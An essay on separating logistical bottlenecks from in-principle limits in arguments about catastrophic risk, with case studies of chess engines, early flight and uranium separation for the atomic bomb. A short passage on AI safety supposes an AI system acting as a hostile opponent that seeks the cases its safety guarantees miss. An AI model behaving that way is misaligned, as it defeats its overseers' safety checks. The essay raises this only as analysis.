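# Telling logistical bottlenecks apart from in-principle limits in arguments about risk

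## Four kinds of limit and their place in arguments about risk

Arguments about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, often rest on a claim that nobody can do some particular thing, such as build a certain weapon, make a machine that outthinks people, or guarantee that an AI system is safe. These claims sound alike but rest on very different kinds of barrier. An *in-principle limit* is a barrier that no amount of money, time or skill can remove, because it follows from a law of nature or a theorem. A *logistical bottleneck* is a barrier caused by a shortage of money, materials, skill, time or organisation, and ending the shortage would remove it. The difference matters a great deal when judging a risk, because a bottleneck can vanish within a few years if a government or a company pays to remove it.

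The distinction is an old one. On 13 March 1869 an article on aviation, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, ended with the verdict that flying was "at present, theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable", a phrase the writer had picked up from one of the "sages" of a workshop. The inventor John Stringfellow had just won a prize for a steam engine that gave slightly more than one horsepower and weighed, with its propeller, about 16 pounds, which is less than many a wild goose. So engine power, in the writer's view, no longer stood in the way. The frame of the wings did. Nobody had a material as strong, stiff and light for its bulk as a goose quill, and "until such materials are discovered man will not fly". The forecast was gloomy but well made, since the writer named the missing thing and so told readers what would overturn it. The goose served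 as an *existence proof*, a known thing that already does what someone says is impossible. (The better-known case against flying machines, by the astronomer Simon Newcomb, came more than thirty years later.)

Philosophers distinguish between logical, physical and practical possibility. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically (or "nomologically") possible if it also breaks no law of nature. It is practically possible if somebody could bring it about with means they have or could get. In 1869, flight was logically and physically possible but not practically possible.

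Practical possibility is the hardest of the four to define. Political philosophers have worked on it because their opponents often dismiss reforms as infeasible. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough definition that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith distinguishes whether an outcome is feasible from how feasible it is. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A), the probability of the outcome given the action, is above zero. Its degree of feasibility depends on the value of P(O | A) for the best action open to any agent. *Hard constraints*, such as contradictions and laws of nature, determine whether an outcome is feasible at all. *Soft constraints*, for which her examples are economic, institutional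 and cultural, only lower its probability. A fruit-pickers' union can harvest a whole vineyard before the grapes rot, but a lone picker almost certainly can't, however hard she works.

The word "hard" can mislead, because Lawford-Smith also applies it to the absolute limit of a budget or a workforce, which she calls a time-sensitive hard constraint. Such a limit makes a building project impossible now but perhaps not next year, so it is a logistical bottleneck. Critics of her account have called the distinction between hard and soft constraints a false one, but their objection does little to weaken an argument about risk, because the useful question about either kind is what would remove it and how soon.

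### What stands behind a limit

In computing and AI, it helps to sort limits by whether they come from a law of nature, the resources required, what a method can do, or a definition.

A *physical limit* follows from laws of nature. The evidence for it is a derivation from a well-tested law, and preferably an experiment as well. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, gives the example of Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature; experimenters confirmed it in 2012. If a limit depends on the law alone, only a mistake in the law would remove it, but a derivation usually also has premises about the apparatus, and those can be false even when the law is right. Markov's best example is the diffraction limit on focusing light. Laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres focuses to a spot no smaller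 than about 69 nanometres, so it looked useless for printing transistors with 65-nanometre features. Chipmakers went on to use it for the 22-nanometre and then the 14-nanometre generations, partly by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. They did this without breaking the law of diffraction, because the false premise was that the stencil has to look like the printed image.

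An *economic limit* comes from cost, supply or the pace of building, given present prices and industry. The evidence for it is price lists, order books and construction times, which go out of date, and more money or time removes it. Economic limits are often the *binding constraint*, the limit that is reached first and sets the outcome now, even though no deep principle lies behind them. Markov compares forecasts for how long Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue. Two calculations from basic physics gave it another 150 and 600 years, while the chip industry's own roadmap, which took account of technology and cost, gave it 10 to 20. These figures don't conflict, and a chip buyer in 2014 could safely ignore the larger ones.

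A *logical limit* follows from definitions alone, and the evidence for it is a proof. The standard example is Turing's theorem that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. People can't remove a logical limit, but they can change the question by relaxing a definition or accepting an answer that doesn't cover every case.

*Algorithmic limits* cause the most confusion because some are in-principle limits and others are bottlenecks. An algorithmic limit is a bound on what a method, or every method of a stated class, can compute with given resources. A bound proved for all methods holds in principle. If particular methods have merely failed, however many, the limit applies only to them, and a better method would remove it. Many limits fall between these two cases because they are well supported but unproved. The conjecture P ≠ NP, roughly that some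 problems whose answers are easy to check have no fast method of solution, has strong evidence but no proof, and Markov puts most algorithmic limits in the same position. A limit can also depend on the class of methods considered. No known method factors large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer, but in theory a quantum computer could.

Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, an introduction to logic for lawyers, show how easily a limit on one method can be mistaken for a limit on all methods. They imagine a law under which a divorcing couple must split their goods into two shares as close in value as possible. With 1,000 items there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to do it, far more than there are particles in the visible universe. They class the task as solvable in principle but hopeless in practice, and doubt that a clever shortcut would help. They are right about a program that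 checks every split, but a textbook method takes the items one at a time and keeps a list of the totals that one partner's share could reach so far. If the items are valued in whole euros and are worth a million altogether, the list never grows much beyond a million entries, and the job takes about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

### A machine that plays chess

Chess has limits of all four kinds, and Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described most of them.

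The logical limit comes from the structure of the game. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules bring every game to an end, so in any position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. By definition, nobody can win a lost position against perfect play. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* describes a computed position in which the winning side needs 243 moves. The defender is certain to lose to a perfect opponent but has a good chance of escaping against a human. The result also depends on the rules. That position is a draw under the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon gives another example. If players could pass, White could always get at least a draw, because White would either have a winning first move or could pass, leaving Black in the same position in mirror image, with no winning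 move either. The proof does not apply to real chess, where players may not pass.

The algorithmic limit concerns the obvious route to perfect play, which is to follow every line to its end and work backwards. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10¹²⁰. Shannon remarked that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (Straight division gives about 10¹⁰⁶, not that it helps.)

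That is a limit on exhaustive search, and Fraenkel (2006) argues that counting moves cannot show that chess is hard for every method. Fraenkel's example is nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from piles. Nim of moderate size has more possible moves than chess, yet a player can see who is winning by writing the pile sizes in binary and checking whether every column holds an even number of ones. Fraenkel still thinks an easy strategy for chess is unlikely, but bases this on better evidence than the number of moves. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N*, proved that perfect play on an n by n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. This bound applies to all methods, so it is an in-principle limit. But it describes how the work grows as the board grows, and the ordinary board has a fixed size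 and a finite list of correct answers. The theorem makes a shortcut for ordinary chess less plausible without excluding one.

The physical limit here is the amount of memory the universe could provide. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated that all the matter in the universe could register about 10⁹⁰ bits, so a tree of all lines of play, with 10¹²⁰ branches, is too big by a factor of 10³⁰. (If gravitation can also hold information, Lloyd's figure rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, roughly the size of the tree, but that part of the calculation awaits a quantum theory of gravity.) However, many lines of play reach the same position, and a perfect player needs only one entry per position. *John's Chess Playground* puts the number of legal positions at about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴. Two bits are enough to mark each as won, drawn or lost, so the whole table would take about 10⁴⁵ bits, far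 below Lloyd's figure. Shannon called the tree and the table "equally impractical", and for an engineer they were. By Lloyd's generous estimate, all the computers in the world in 2001 held 10²¹ bits, and the table would need about 10²⁴ times as much. But no known physical law rules out the table, so it is in a different class from the tree.

An economic limit is a limit set by money. Shannon would have liked a special computer with a "chess organ" in place of the usual arithmetic unit, but he gave up the idea because of the initial cost. Forty-seven years later, IBM had paid for such a machine, Deep Blue, which ran on custom chess chips and beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Plus' *Practice makes perfect* gives the score as two wins, one loss and three draws.

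Of the four barriers, only the economic one had moved. Lost positions were still lost, exhaustive search was still infeasible, and the game tree was still too large to fit in the universe. Deep Blue won anyway because beating Kasparov, who was not a perfect player, did not require perfect play. Shannon had anticipated this. He wrote that a machine that plays legal chess is trivial, one that plays perfect chess is impractical, and the aim should be skilful play. His design looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula (a queen counts nine, a rook five, and so on). *Othello is Solved* (2023) lists chess, Go, shogi and Othello as games with software of superhuman strength, but it announces a solution only for Othello. That solution is a weak one, meaning that it gives the result of perfect play from the opening position and a strategy for reaching it. Machines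 surpassed the best humans at the other three games without achieving perfect play.

### Where limits enter an argument about risk

Either side in a debate about risk can appeal to limits. One reassuring argument is that nobody can build the feared technology, so there is no danger. This tacitly assumes that the limit lies below the point where the danger begins, and that every route to the danger runs into it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) describes a version of this argument about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had pointed out that "there are many fundamental limits within the universe", and Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, had listed some, from the speed of light to the fact that a player who has completely solved checkers cannot get any better at it. The items on the list are sound enough, but the argument works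 only if the ceiling is near human level, and none of them puts it there. The argument also includes no figure for *headroom*, the ratio between a limit and the present level of whatever it limits. In chess, for example, the limit is perfect play, and the human champion turned out to be well below it.

Shannon found a similar mistake in Edgar Allan Poe's essay on the Maelzel Automaton, a supposed chess-playing machine that toured in the nineteenth century. Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that sometimes wins. Because the Automaton sometimes lost, he concluded that it was not a machine. His conclusion was true, since a chess master was hiding inside, but that does not make his reasoning correct.

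People who are worried about a technology have their own version of the argument, which is that no law of physics forbids it, so it is coming. This assumes that people eventually do whatever is physically possible, and do it soon enough to matter. Dornbusch (2026) reports in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* that Elon Musk wrote in September 2026 that "chess will be fully solved one day". Musk may be right, since the table of positions breaks no law of physics. But he gave no date or method, and a 10⁴⁵-bit table is a poor basis for a forecast. Dornbusch grants Musk's other point, that few legal moves are worth considering, but objects to the word "solved", which in game theory requires mathematically determining the result of perfect play.

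Lawford-Smith places feasibility between possibility and likelihood. Her definition uses P(O | A), the chance of success *given that someone makes the best attempt*. To get from "possible" to "coming", a forecast also needs a date and the chance that anyone with the means will make that attempt. Where many rich organisations badly want the same thing, the attempt is close to certain, so assuming it does little harm. Forecasters must still estimate the chance of success and the date, and even specialists get these wrong. The chip industry once predicted in its roadmap that a generation of processors would run at 10 gigahertz, but they ran at 3 to 4. Markov blames forecasters who assumed solutions long before anyone had developed them and who overlooked important limits.

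Another alarming argument is that such a system cannot be safe because, by a theorem, nobody can prove that it is safe. This follows only if safety requires a guarantee that covers every case, and hardly anything that people call safe meets that standard. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of impossibility theorems and concluded that those about deduction "deny 100%-guarantees for security". They also found that some of the theorems are too specific, or have too many unstated assumptions, to apply widely. Joosten and Montoya García derive from Turing's theorem that no virus scanner can be infallible. Fallible scanners still catch viruses, and Joosten and Montoya García point out that one may still be able to prove that a particular program stops on a particular input.

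How much the missing guarantee matters depends on whether an intelligent opponent is looking for the gap. Brcic and Yampolskiy treat safety as a search for worst-case guarantees, in a game against an ideal adversary. A low failure rate may be enough against accidents, because they are not aimed at the cases that engineers failed to cover. An intelligent opponent looks for those cases, so if the AI system is itself the opponent, a low failure rate in ordinary use should not reassure its designers much. The argument from unprovability is therefore strongest for systems that are both capable and hostile. Deciding whether a given system is both requires evidence about that system, which the theorem does not provide.

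## Heavier-than-air flight: the argument from weight, 1888 to 1908

History offers one way to test claims of impossibility, because we now know whether many of them were right. A case history can show exactly where an inference failed, but not how often such inferences fail, because people retell the famous mistakes and forget the sceptics who were right.

Flight is still worth studying closely because two of its best-known sceptics, the geologist Joseph LeConte and the astronomer Simon Newcomb, explained their reasoning step by step, so a reader can find the step that went wrong. Both started from a true law about size and weight and used it to argue that a machine big enough to carry a person would be too heavy to fly.

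### LeConte's fifty-pound ceiling

LeConte taught at the University of California and published his argument in Popular Science Monthly in 1888. It starts from what engineers now call the square-cube law. Doubling an animal's length, breadth and thickness multiplies its weight by eight, because weight follows volume. It multiplies the strength of a muscle or bone by only four, because that strength depends on the area of its cross-section. So a large animal has less strength per pound than a small one of the same shape, and beyond some size it can't get off the ground.

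LeConte then used birds to estimate that size. Popular Science's *A Flying Machine*, a newspaper extract from the article, gives the rest of the reasoning. The heaviest flying birds weigh about fifty pounds, and natural selection has never produced heavier ones, despite having ages to do so. LeConte argued that because a bird is far more effective than any machine engineers can hope to build, a successful flying machine can't weigh more than fifty pounds either. But a machine with its fuel and an engineer must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds. LeConte concluded that a true flying machine, one that raises, sustains and propels itself, was physically impossible.

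That is a claim about an in-principle limit, and only the square-cube law could support one. The fifty-pound figure comes from observing living birds. Palaeontologists have since found heavier fliers, including an extinct bird, *Argentavis*, that may have weighed 150 pounds. Unlike a bird, a machine also doesn't have to grow, feed itself or take off without a runway.

LeConte's argument is weakest in the step from birds to machines. Birds do fly very efficiently, as he said, but a designer can make up for an inefficient wing with a stronger engine, and nothing in LeConte's premises limited how much power an engine could produce for its weight. He needed a figure for that limit and another for the power required to keep a pound in the air, and he had neither in 1888.

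### Langley's whirling table

Samuel Langley, an astronomer who later ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had begun measuring the second of these figures a year earlier. At the Allegheny Observatory in Pennsylvania he built a "whirling table" driven by a steam engine. Its two 30-foot wooden arms carried flat plates through the air at up to about 70 miles an hour. In one experiment the apparatus released a level plate, which dropped four feet while the arm carried it forward. The plate took longer to fall than it did from a stationary arm, and the faster the arm moved, the longer it took.

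In *Experiments in Aerodynamics* (1891), Langley also measured the air pressure on plates tilted at small angles and found it was about twenty times what a formula derived from Newton's *Principia* predicted. Experimenters early in the century had found the same thing, but few people noticed, and writers "of the highest repute" kept deducing from the accepted theory that mechanical flight was practically impossible. Langley commented that mathematics applied to physics is only as trustworthy as the data it uses.

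His main result was that one horsepower, properly applied, could hold up more than 200 pounds at about 45 miles an hour. Engineers had recently built steam engines that weighed less than 10 pounds per horsepower. On these figures, an engine could hold up twenty times its own weight, leaving most of the lift for wings, fuel and a pilot.

Langley explained about six years later that the factor of twenty was too generous, because it applied to bare plates in perfectly level flight. In a real machine, losses in the transmission and the propellers would leave only a half to a quarter of the engine's power, and the bracing wires would add friction. Before any allowance for the wires, that reduces 200 pounds per horsepower to between 50 and 100, which Langley thought was still enough for flight.

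Langley erred in the other direction. Because he found friction negligible on his plates, he concluded that faster flight takes less power, up to some very high speed. For a complete aeroplane, the power needed stops falling at quite a modest speed and then rises steeply. But he acknowledged that his experiments did not prove that anyone could steer such a machine or land it safely, and he expected the main obstacles to lie there.

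These experiments made LeConte reconsider. In a second article, in 1894, he wrote that the remaining obstacles were launching, landing and stability. His objection now rested on skills that nobody yet had, rather than on a law of nature.

Langley's own trials bore him out. He built more than thirty versions of a small model driven by twisted rubber, mostly to learn how to balance it, and the early flights lasted three or four seconds. Weight was a problem too. His first steam model was meant to weigh 25 pounds but weighed closer to 50 and produced about half the power he had planned. When he finally had a model with enough power, in late 1893, he could not get it into the air. He repeatedly took it thirty miles down the Potomac to a houseboat, where even a light breeze wrenched it about on its launching gear. HistoryNet describes another launch in which a wing twisted and the machine rolled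 into the river, which Langley blamed on a wire snagged on the launching apparatus. In May 1896, one of his unmanned steam machines, weighing about 25 pounds, flew more than half a mile.

### Newcomb's new metal

Newcomb knew this work, since he was one of three scientists to whom the Smithsonian had referred Langley's 1891 memoir. *Is the Airship Coming?*, which he published in McClure's Magazine ten years later, applied the square-cube law to wings. If two flying machines have exactly the same shape and one is twice the size of the other in every dimension, the larger weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing surface. Newcomb reckoned that its engine would give more than four times the power but less than eight. He concluded that every increase in size makes flight harder, and that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and "carry nothing heavier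 than an insect", although Langley's 25-pound machine had flown five years earlier.

Newcomb thought inventors would have to discover "some new metal or some new force" to carry even one man. The metal he described would be strong enough to make a powerful engine with little weight, and a sheet of it twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Such a sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so it would weigh about three tons in steel and a little over one in aluminium, which was already on sale in 1901. But no metal could make a sheet that wide and thin as stiff as a board.

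The claims so far are about physics, or at least about materials. Newcomb's doubts about cost are economic, and he kept them separate by granting, for the sake of argument, that a flying machine was possible. He could hardly conceive that a Bostonian with wings would reach New York faster or more cheaply than by rail. He also believed that air resistance was most of what an express train had to overcome, and that an airship would meet just as much. Much of the cost of moving goods comes from loading and unloading, and he thought that sending a pair of shoes from a New York shop to the buyer's home cost more than shipping it across the Atlantic.

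He worried that a flying machine whose engine failed "would fall to the ground like a wounded bird", whereas a steamship would float until help came. Part of this argument is physical, since a wing needs motion to give lift. The rest depends on how often engines fail, what a pilot can do when one does, and how much danger passengers will accept, all of which can change.

Newcomb returned to the subject in The Independent on 22 October 1903 and said explicitly which kind of limit he meant. Today in Science History quotes him as thinking it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than any bird. He doubted whether anyone, with the knowledge of the time, could make a successful machine out of steel, cloth and wire, driven by steam or electricity. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the article, reported that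 he considered the scaling law more fundamental than the other difficulties.

Newcomb reprinted the article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* in 1906, with some passages from the earlier one. He called his case against any combination of known substances, machinery and forces as complete as the demonstration of a physical fact can be. He allowed that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, together with some unsuspected force to exploit it, might change this conclusion. Confining the claim to known materials was sensible, but it also made the claim harder to prove, because a proof would have to cover every design using them, and the scaling law compares only machines of the same design.

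Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, pointed out that a builder can escape the law by changing the model as it grows, in effect using many small machines instead of one large one. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" and said he had meant the law to cover only two machines on the same model. He allowed that ten thousand of the watchmaker's flyers might carry a man, but asked how anyone would combine their forces. That is a fair engineering question, but it does not prove that combining them is impossible.

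### The missing speed

Newcomb's comparison has a simpler fault, which is that it leaves out speed. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and tilt. Now double the machine in every dimension. The weight goes up eight times and S goes up four times, while ρ and C stay as they were. To carry the extra weight, v² has to double, so the machine has to fly √2 or about 1.41 times as fast. A machine sixteen times the size has to fly four times as fast. None of this calls for a new metal.

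Newcomb could have found the missing piece, the effect of speed on lift, in work he already knew. Langley had measured the pressure on plates at speeds from 11 to 67 miles an hour and found that it rose with the square of the speed, with no departure he could detect. In the 1903 argument, Newcomb himself explains that for any given tilt one can calculate a speed at which a flat wing will "bear any required weight". A few pages later he imagines a flying machine small enough for a watch-case, able to carry one button. He writes that a machine twice as large in every dimension may carry two or three buttons but not more than four. That is true if both fly at the same speed, but the larger one can carry eight if it flies 1.41 times as fast.

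Eight weeks after the article appeared, on 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four powered flights in North Carolina. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter in a NASA history, reproduces Orville's telegram to their father, which gives an average speed through the air of 31 miles an hour. The machine had about 510 square feet of wing and weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, fifteen times LeConte's limit. At 31 miles an hour, the dynamic pressure, ½ρv², is roughly 2.5 pounds per square foot, so a lift coefficient of 0.6, which is ordinary for a curved wing, is enough to lift the whole weight.

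An even heavier machine had already lifted off its rails in 1894, during a test in England. It was steam-driven, weighed more than three tons, and was built by the inventor Hiram Maxim. Maxim recalled in *Natural and Artificial Flight* that when he began, few people believed a large heavier-than-air machine would ever be possible. Newcomb cited Maxim's experiments as proof that a wing with enough speed will rise. But as far as Newcomb knew, Maxim had not followed them up, and Newcomb took this as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable. This is weak evidence, because inventors give up for many reasons, including money.

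The critics were right, though, that the square-cube law makes large machines harder to build. If the doubled machine keeps its shape and tilt, it needs eight times the thrust, and because it also flies 1.41 times as fast, it needs about 11.3 times the power. On Newcomb's estimate, an engine eight times as heavy gives at most eight times the power, so each pound of the larger engine has to deliver at least 1.41 times as much as before. Whether the larger machine can still fly depends on how much power the smaller one had to spare, which Langley had measured and Newcomb left out.

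The Wrights had just enough power to fly. The aviation historian Tom Crouch writes in Invention & Technology that their engine weighed about 200 pounds with its fuel and produced about 12.5 horsepower. Their aeroplane weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, within the range of 50 to 100 that follows from Langley's corrected figures. The engine and fuel alone weighed 16 pounds per horsepower. Scientific American calculated in 1869 that Stringfellow's prize-winning steam engine weighed only about 12 pounds per horsepower, including the boiler. That figure leaves out water and fuel, which favours the steam engine, but the comparison still gives little reason to think the Wrights had found a new force.

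The law also applies to the frame. In a machine twice the size, every spar has to carry eight times the load on four times the cross-section, so a wing that designers keep enlarging will eventually break. Newcomb had been looking for a sheet of metal that was stiff by itself, but the Wrights got their stiffness from the shape of the structure, with two wings of wood and cloth joined by struts and wires, much like the truss of a bridge. Newcomb's argument, like the one from the diffraction limit in chipmaking, combined a correct physical law with a wrong premise about the apparatus.

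### Control, cost and war

If weight had been the limiting factor, the builder whose engine had the most power for its weight should have flown first. Crouch notes that Langley's engine for his full-sized machine gave four times the power of the Wrights' for about the same weight. That machine fell into the Potomac twice in 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

The limiting problem was control. Chanute, an engineer who advised the Wrights, had divided artificial flight into at least ten problems. He judged that keeping the machine balanced in all conditions was "by far the most important" and that inventors should solve it first. He hoped for a machine that would balance itself, but the Wrights left balancing to the pilot and spent several seasons learning to do it on gliders. LeConte's second list of obstacles was therefore a good one, and Langley was right to remark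 in 1891 that steering and landing only looked like secondary difficulties.

Newcomb saw the landing problem too, but he treated it as close to unanswerable. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he imagines the owner of an aeroplane in full flight and asks, "How is he ever going to stop?" If the pilot slows down, he begins to fall, and if he tilts the wing further, he adds resistance. Pilots land by tilting the wing. Close to the ground, the pilot raises the nose, and the steeper angle keeps up the lift for a few more seconds while the added resistance slows the aeroplane. If the engine fails in flight, the pilot can lower the nose to keep up speed and glide down. Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides in Germany in the 1890s without an engine. He also died of a fall in 1896, so Newcomb was right to think the danger serious.

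Several of Newcomb's other points were sound. He rejected the popular reply that, after so many wonders, nothing is impossible. He had a good recent example in an expedition that Congress had paid for, which went to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. He thought this was no more sensible than trying to raise the tide in New York Harbor with explosives. He was also right that a bird proves only that something of a bird's weight can fly. Somebody had to settle by measurement whether a machine could fly with a 150-pound man on board.

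By 1908 he had accepted that flight was possible but now doubted its usefulness. According to *The Limits of Flight* (1908), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, he argued in a new article that aeroplanes would never compete with ships and railways, because carrying more weight takes more wing and the wing soon becomes unmanageable. He had made the same argument in 1901, and he again left out the effect of speed. He thought balloons had better prospects, since their lift grows with their volume, but estimated that one able to compete with an ocean steamer would have to be at least half a mile long.

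The economic forecast was partly right. Ships still carry most intercontinental freight, and most transatlantic passengers went by sea until the late 1950s. But the forecast could become outdated because it depended on engines, fares and safety records, all of which changed.

Newcomb also considered war, where a mistaken reassurance can do more harm. The Dominion reports that he ruled out the aeroplane as a weapon. He thought airships would have to stay two miles up to be safe from rifles, and could hardly hit anything with a bomb from that height. His article appeared in September 1908, the same month that the Century Magazine published *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908), with an editor's note that the brothers had contracted to deliver a complete machine to the United States government. Three years later an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya.

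In 1911, Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened with Newcomb's argument that men could not fly "long distances through the air" with known materials. The Wrights' flights of 1903 all lasted under a minute and so had not strictly refuted this, but Atwood's flight of more than a thousand miles did.

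## The atomic bomb: separating uranium and the fear of igniting the air, 1933 to 1979

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bombs had heard a few years earlier that nobody could separate enough of the rare form of uranium to make one. That claim was proved wrong within seven years, after the United States had spent about two billion dollars. The physicists also relied on a second claim of impossibility, that an atomic explosion cannot set fire to the atmosphere. The Wrights could answer Newcomb by building an aeroplane, but nobody could safely test this claim. No recalculation since 1942 has overturned it. Leading physicists made both claims, so their reputations don't help to tell which was the real limit.

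### Rutherford's proton beam

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The journal Nature reported his warning that expecting power from the transmutation of atoms was "the merest moonshine". Newspapers made the remark sound broader. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a news-agency item in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported him as saying that experiments had disproved the hope that splitting the atom "would release the mighty energy of nature".

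According to the physics blog Backreaction (2011), he was discussing only one method, the reactions set off by a beam of protons from John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton's new accelerator, which was about as promising a source of power as antimatter from a particle laboratory would be today. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, and most of the protons in a beam lose their speed among the target's electrons without reaching a nucleus. The few that hit released more energy than they had carried, but the machine also had to supply energy for all the protons that missed. The products of each reaction also didn't set off another.

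A better method could remove that limit by using neutrons, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, later recalled that a report of Rutherford's talk had set him thinking about a chain reaction, in which a nucleus that absorbs one neutron gives off two, but he knew of no element that would do this. At the end of 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms have about half the mass of uranium atoms. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and experimenters soon found that each such fission frees more than one neutron on average.

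Rutherford never doubted that the atom held energy. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that someone might release it before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. His "moonshine" remark was about proton beams, so it was a poor reason to feel reassured about atomic weapons.

### Bohr and the rare isotope

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who brought the news of fission to the United States in January 1939, had a better reason for thinking a bomb out of reach. On 5 February, over breakfast in Princeton, the physicist George Placzek told him that his model of fission must be nonsense. Uranium captures neutrons unusually readily at an energy of about 25 electronvolts, and fission showed no matching peak. Back in his office, Bohr saw that two isotopes, forms of the same element with different masses, could explain this. Uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 per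 cent of natural uranium, was capturing the neutrons, while the fission came from uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent. (Bohr's collaborator John Wheeler bet Placzek $18.36 against one cent that the rare isotope was responsible, because a proton weighs 1,836 times as much as an electron. Placzek paid up by money order.)

According to the journal Inference, Bohr concluded, to his relief, that nuclear weapons were impossible to produce. The two uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by repeatedly exploiting a mass difference of little more than 1 per cent. Bohr later remarked that doing this on the necessary scale would take the resources of an entire country. SHiPS's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939* gives a stronger version from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, in which Bohr says that nobody will manage it "unless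 you turn the United States into one huge factory". Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, recalled in The New York Review of Books that when Bohr left America in 1939, he did not expect an explosive use of fission soon.

The word "unless" makes this a claim about a logistical bottleneck. The severity of the bottleneck depended on how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, which nobody knew in February 1939.

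A neutron freed inside a lump of uranium-235 may split another nucleus or escape through the surface. By the square-cube law, a larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Below a certain mass, called the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. Since every gram has to come through a separation plant, the critical mass largely determines how big the plant must be and how long it must run. Bohr could have stayed relieved if the critical mass had been thousands of tonnes, but if it was a pound or so, even Britain could consider paying to separate it in the middle of a war.

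Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, made the estimate in early 1940. They began the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) by granting that earlier arguments "seemed to exclude this possibility". Those arguments concerned ordinary uranium, in which uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons. Physicists had not seriously considered nearly pure uranium-235, for which Frisch and Peierls calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams.

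In the non-technical part of the memorandum, Frisch and Peierls admitted that they knew too little about large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably, but called it "certainly not prohibitive". They reckoned that about 100,000 separating tubes would produce 100 grams a day, enough to reach their estimated critical mass of 600 grams in six days. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, puts the modern value at about 46 kilograms, which the same plant would need fifteen months to make. Reed attributes the error to their overestimating how readily uranium-235 undergoes fission. This made the critical radius about four times too small and, because mass increases with the cube of the radius, the critical mass more than seventy times too small.

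In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed still calls the analysis "fundamentally sound". That seems fair, and Frisch and Peierls also told their readers that the only uncertainty was the critical size. They wrote that a much larger critical size would make a bomb harder to build, and that separating a small sample of uranium would settle the question. Their judgement about cost was shakier because it depended on this uncertain number. Their belief that a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention also depended on it, and the plants the Americans built were very large.

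The low figure also made the danger look more urgent. Frisch and Peierls warned that Germany might already be making the weapon, because all the theoretical data had been published, and that the most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. By Reed's account, their memorandum started the British programme, and the report of the committee that examined it, finished in the summer of 1941, significantly influenced the American one. The seventyfold error thus helped start the work that confirmed the memorandum's conclusion. Had Frisch and Peierls calculated 46 kilograms, they might have hesitated to write "certainly not prohibitive".

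### What the separation cost

By November 1941 American scientists had a more cautious estimate. A National Academy of Sciences committee (1941) reported that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, a range that includes the modern figure. The committee expected the separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million and the rest of the work about $30 million. It thought bombs might be available in three or four years with all possible effort.

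The committee forecast the time accurately, but its cost estimates were far too low. Its report is dated 6 November 1941, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima exactly three years and nine months later. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, spent about $2 billion, some fifteen times the committee's highest estimate. Part of the excess paid for a second route to a bomb that the committee had not costed, but the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee alone cost around ten times that estimate.

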